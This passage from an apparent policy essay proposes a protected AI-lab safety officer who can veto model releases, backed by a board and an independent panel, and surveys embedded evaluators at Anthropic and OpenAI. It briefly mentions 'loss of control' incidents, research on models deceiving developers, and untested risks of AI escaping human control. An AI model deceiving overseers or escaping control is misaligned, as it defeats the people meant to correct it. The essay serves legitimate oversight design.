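Finally, the lab would have to tell a regulator within 24 hours if anyone overrode the officer or tried to. The panel would notify the regulator separately, so a chief executive could not suppress the news. California's attorney general seems a suitable recipient. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over what he called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He sued about four months after the best known of them, the Hugging Face break-in, so quicker notice could let him act sooner.

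| Clause | What could create it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by both bodies | Charter or statute, or more weakly a contract | The board and shareholders, by amending the charter, unless the panel can veto the change |
| Single five-year term | Contract, charter or statute | Under a contract, the lab and the officer together, or the lab alone if it pays damages |
| Removal only if both agree | Charter or statute, since a contract would mostly bring damages | The board and shareholders for a charter, the legislature for a statute |
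| Direct access | Contract, charter or statute | The board alone, if it granted access only by a resolution |
| Protected budget | Contract, with cash paid in advance into an independent account, or statute | The lab and the panel together, though management could still delay the computing power |
| Notice to a regulator | Contract or charter for the notice, but only a statute could make the regulator respond | The parties to the contract, the lab's owners or the legislature |

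The difference between a contract and a charter matters most when the company wants to remove the officer. If an employer breaks an executive's contract, American courts usually award money rather than order the employer to take the executive back, and a lab expecting $500 million from a release could easily afford that. But an act that violates a company's charter can be void, so if the charter required the panel's agreement to dismiss the officer, a dismissal without it might have no legal effect. To keep the board and other shareholders from deleting that clause, the company could give the panel one share without economic rights, like the Class T share at Anthropic, and require the consent of that share's holder for any change to the clause.

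A statute would be even stronger, and rival labs would have to follow it too. But without waiting for a law, a lab could adopt everything except the regulator's duty to respond.

These clauses protect the officer, but the lab also needs a default rule for releasing models. Every release would require the officer's written approval. If the officer refused, the lab could release the model only if both the board and the panel voted for it, so either could block the release.

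In the refused-release case, the chief executive would gain little by suspending the officer. The suspension would be invalid, and the model would still lack an approval. He could lock the officer out and order the release anyway, but his engineers would then have to carry out a release that the charter forbade.

### What embedded evaluators can tell the backers

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a lab, could help the board and the panel judge whether the officer was right. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access" (quoted in NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

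Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture would have trouble meeting.

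Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is much better. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

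According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR, and compares the arrangement to regulators keeping permanent inspectors inside big banks. The daily access may well be similar, but bank inspectors work for the state, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR would therefore be a poor backer itself, though it could be a good source of information for one.

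An earlier METR study gives some idea of how well this could work. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR published this estimate even though it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace.

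However, the public could not check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. He added that the study had begun well before the September commitment and was separate from it. His reason for keeping the evidence from rivals is plausible, but it doesn't apply to a panel bound by confidentiality. Both of the officer's backers should therefore receive every evaluator's report unredacted.

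OpenAI's first agreements are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access.

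Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which would probably include a model whose release had been refused. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions directly to the committee. This route to the committee is probably the most valuable term in the agreement for a safety officer. Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

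Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a longer engagement. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI. They may publicly explain the limits of their work, but unless they first involve OpenAI, they can have substantive conversations only with employees it has approved. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. A chief executive who suspended a safety officer could presumably take the officer off the approved list the same day.

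Another OpenAI evaluator, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, and METR's first assessment there covers a single large training run. thezvi objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what a suspended officer would most want checked. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is a reasonable defence of the evaluations as a pilot, but they don't fulfil the pledge.

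Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is, the firings might lead a cautious employee to avoid evaluators, so the officer's contract should explicitly permit contact with them.

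Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. METR's study at Anthropic took more than five times as long as the officer's backers would have in the refused-release case. Evaluators who already knew the model could probably answer a narrower question, such as whether the officer's failed test was sound, in two weeks.

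### If the same founders choose both backers

The arrangement would fail if the founders controlled both the board and the panel, but they could do serious damage without choosing the whole panel.

If the founders wanted the officer gone, and each of the five panel members had an independent 30% chance of agreeing, a majority would agree about 16% of the time. If the founders had chosen two of the members, and those two always voted with them, they would need only one of the other three and would get a majority about 66% of the time.

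This is why an attorney general approves the first members in the arrangement above. The founders should have no say in later appointments, and the panel's money should come from a fund that the lab has already paid into. These rules would not stop founders from befriending panel members or persuading them privately. The panel would need its own technical advice, and ideally it should hear from the officer before it hears from the chief executive.

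### If the backers deadlock

If the board and the panel disagreed about removing the officer, the officer would stay. If they disagreed about a refusal to release a model, it would stay unreleased. These defaults favour the officer, as they should during a two-week dispute, but an endless deadlock could seriously damage a lab. A panel that distrusted management might block one model after another without deciding what would make them safe.

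A refusal could therefore expire after 60 days unless the panel renewed it and published a summary of its reasons, with an evaluator's opinion attached. Management could still try to wait out the 60 days, but holding out for two weeks would no longer be enough. The panel could block the release of a dangerous model for years if the evidence supported doing so.

An appointment could also deadlock if the board disliked everyone on the shortlist. The board might leave the post empty on purpose, as Anthropic's nominating committee could do with the seventh seat on the company's board. A deputy approved in advance by both bodies should take over with full powers, so that neither body gains from a vacancy.

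Adding a tie-breaker, such as a retired judge, would end deadlocks faster. But whoever broke the ties would hold most of the real authority, and the founders would want a say in choosing that person.

### If the officer is wrong

A protected officer will sometimes block a model that is safe enough. Suppose each body would independently uphold a justified refusal 70% of the time and a mistaken one 20% of the time.

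| What it takes to uphold a refusal | Justified refusals upheld | Mistaken refusals upheld |
|---|---|---|
| One body, acting alone | 70% | 20% |
| Either of the two | 91% | 36% |
| Both together | 49% | 4% |

If either body could uphold a refusal, many more correct refusals would stand, but so would more than a third of the mistaken ones. An officer who made two mistaken refusals a year would still delay a safe model after review about 0.7 times a year on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a dangerous release would be. A lab that worried mainly about embarrassing errors might reasonably prefer a weaker rule.

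It is hard to tell whether an officer is too cautious. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks test results may reveal little about how systems behave outside the test settings (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

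Well-informed people can also disagree in good faith. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A safety officer could reasonably have blocked a release over that threshold, and a chief executive could reasonably have overruled the officer because the risk was low.

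An officer's mistaken approvals are also easier to detect than mistaken refusals. The public may find out within days that a model the officer cleared is dangerous, but nobody sees a blocked model behave well in public. The backers should ask evaluators to retest blocked models with new safeguards and keep a record of the results. A long series of refusals that evaluators could not support would be a good reason to dismiss an officer, but one doubtful refusal would not.

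An officer can also be wrong by approving too much, and the removal rule protects that officer equally. A board that wanted releases could block the dismissal of a lax officer, however worried the panel was. The fixed term limits this problem, but five years is a long time. The panel should therefore be able to stop a release that the officer has approved if an evaluator reports a serious danger.

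### Whom the officer would answer to

A chief executive might fairly object that someone who could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars should answer to somebody. The officer would answer to the board and the panel, and would have to give both written reasons for every refusal. The board and the panel together could dismiss the officer without proving anything, so the officer would be easier to remove than a German data protection officer. The officer would not answer to the chief executive, because that would defeat the purpose of the office.

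The objection is stronger against the panel because its members choose their own successors, and Fried and Reiter think guardians of that kind answer to nobody. Limiting the panel's powers would help. It could protect one officer and hold back models, but it could not run the company, spend its money or choose its chief executive. Its members could serve single, staggered terms, and a court could remove any of them for misconduct.

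Neither body is elected by the public. A refusal might delay a model that would have helped doctors or small businesses, and those people would have no vote, as they have none now when the chief executive decides. A yearly public count of refusals, reversals and days of delay would at least let legislators see whether the officer was blocking too much. If the count stayed at zero for five years, they might question whether the officer was doing the job.
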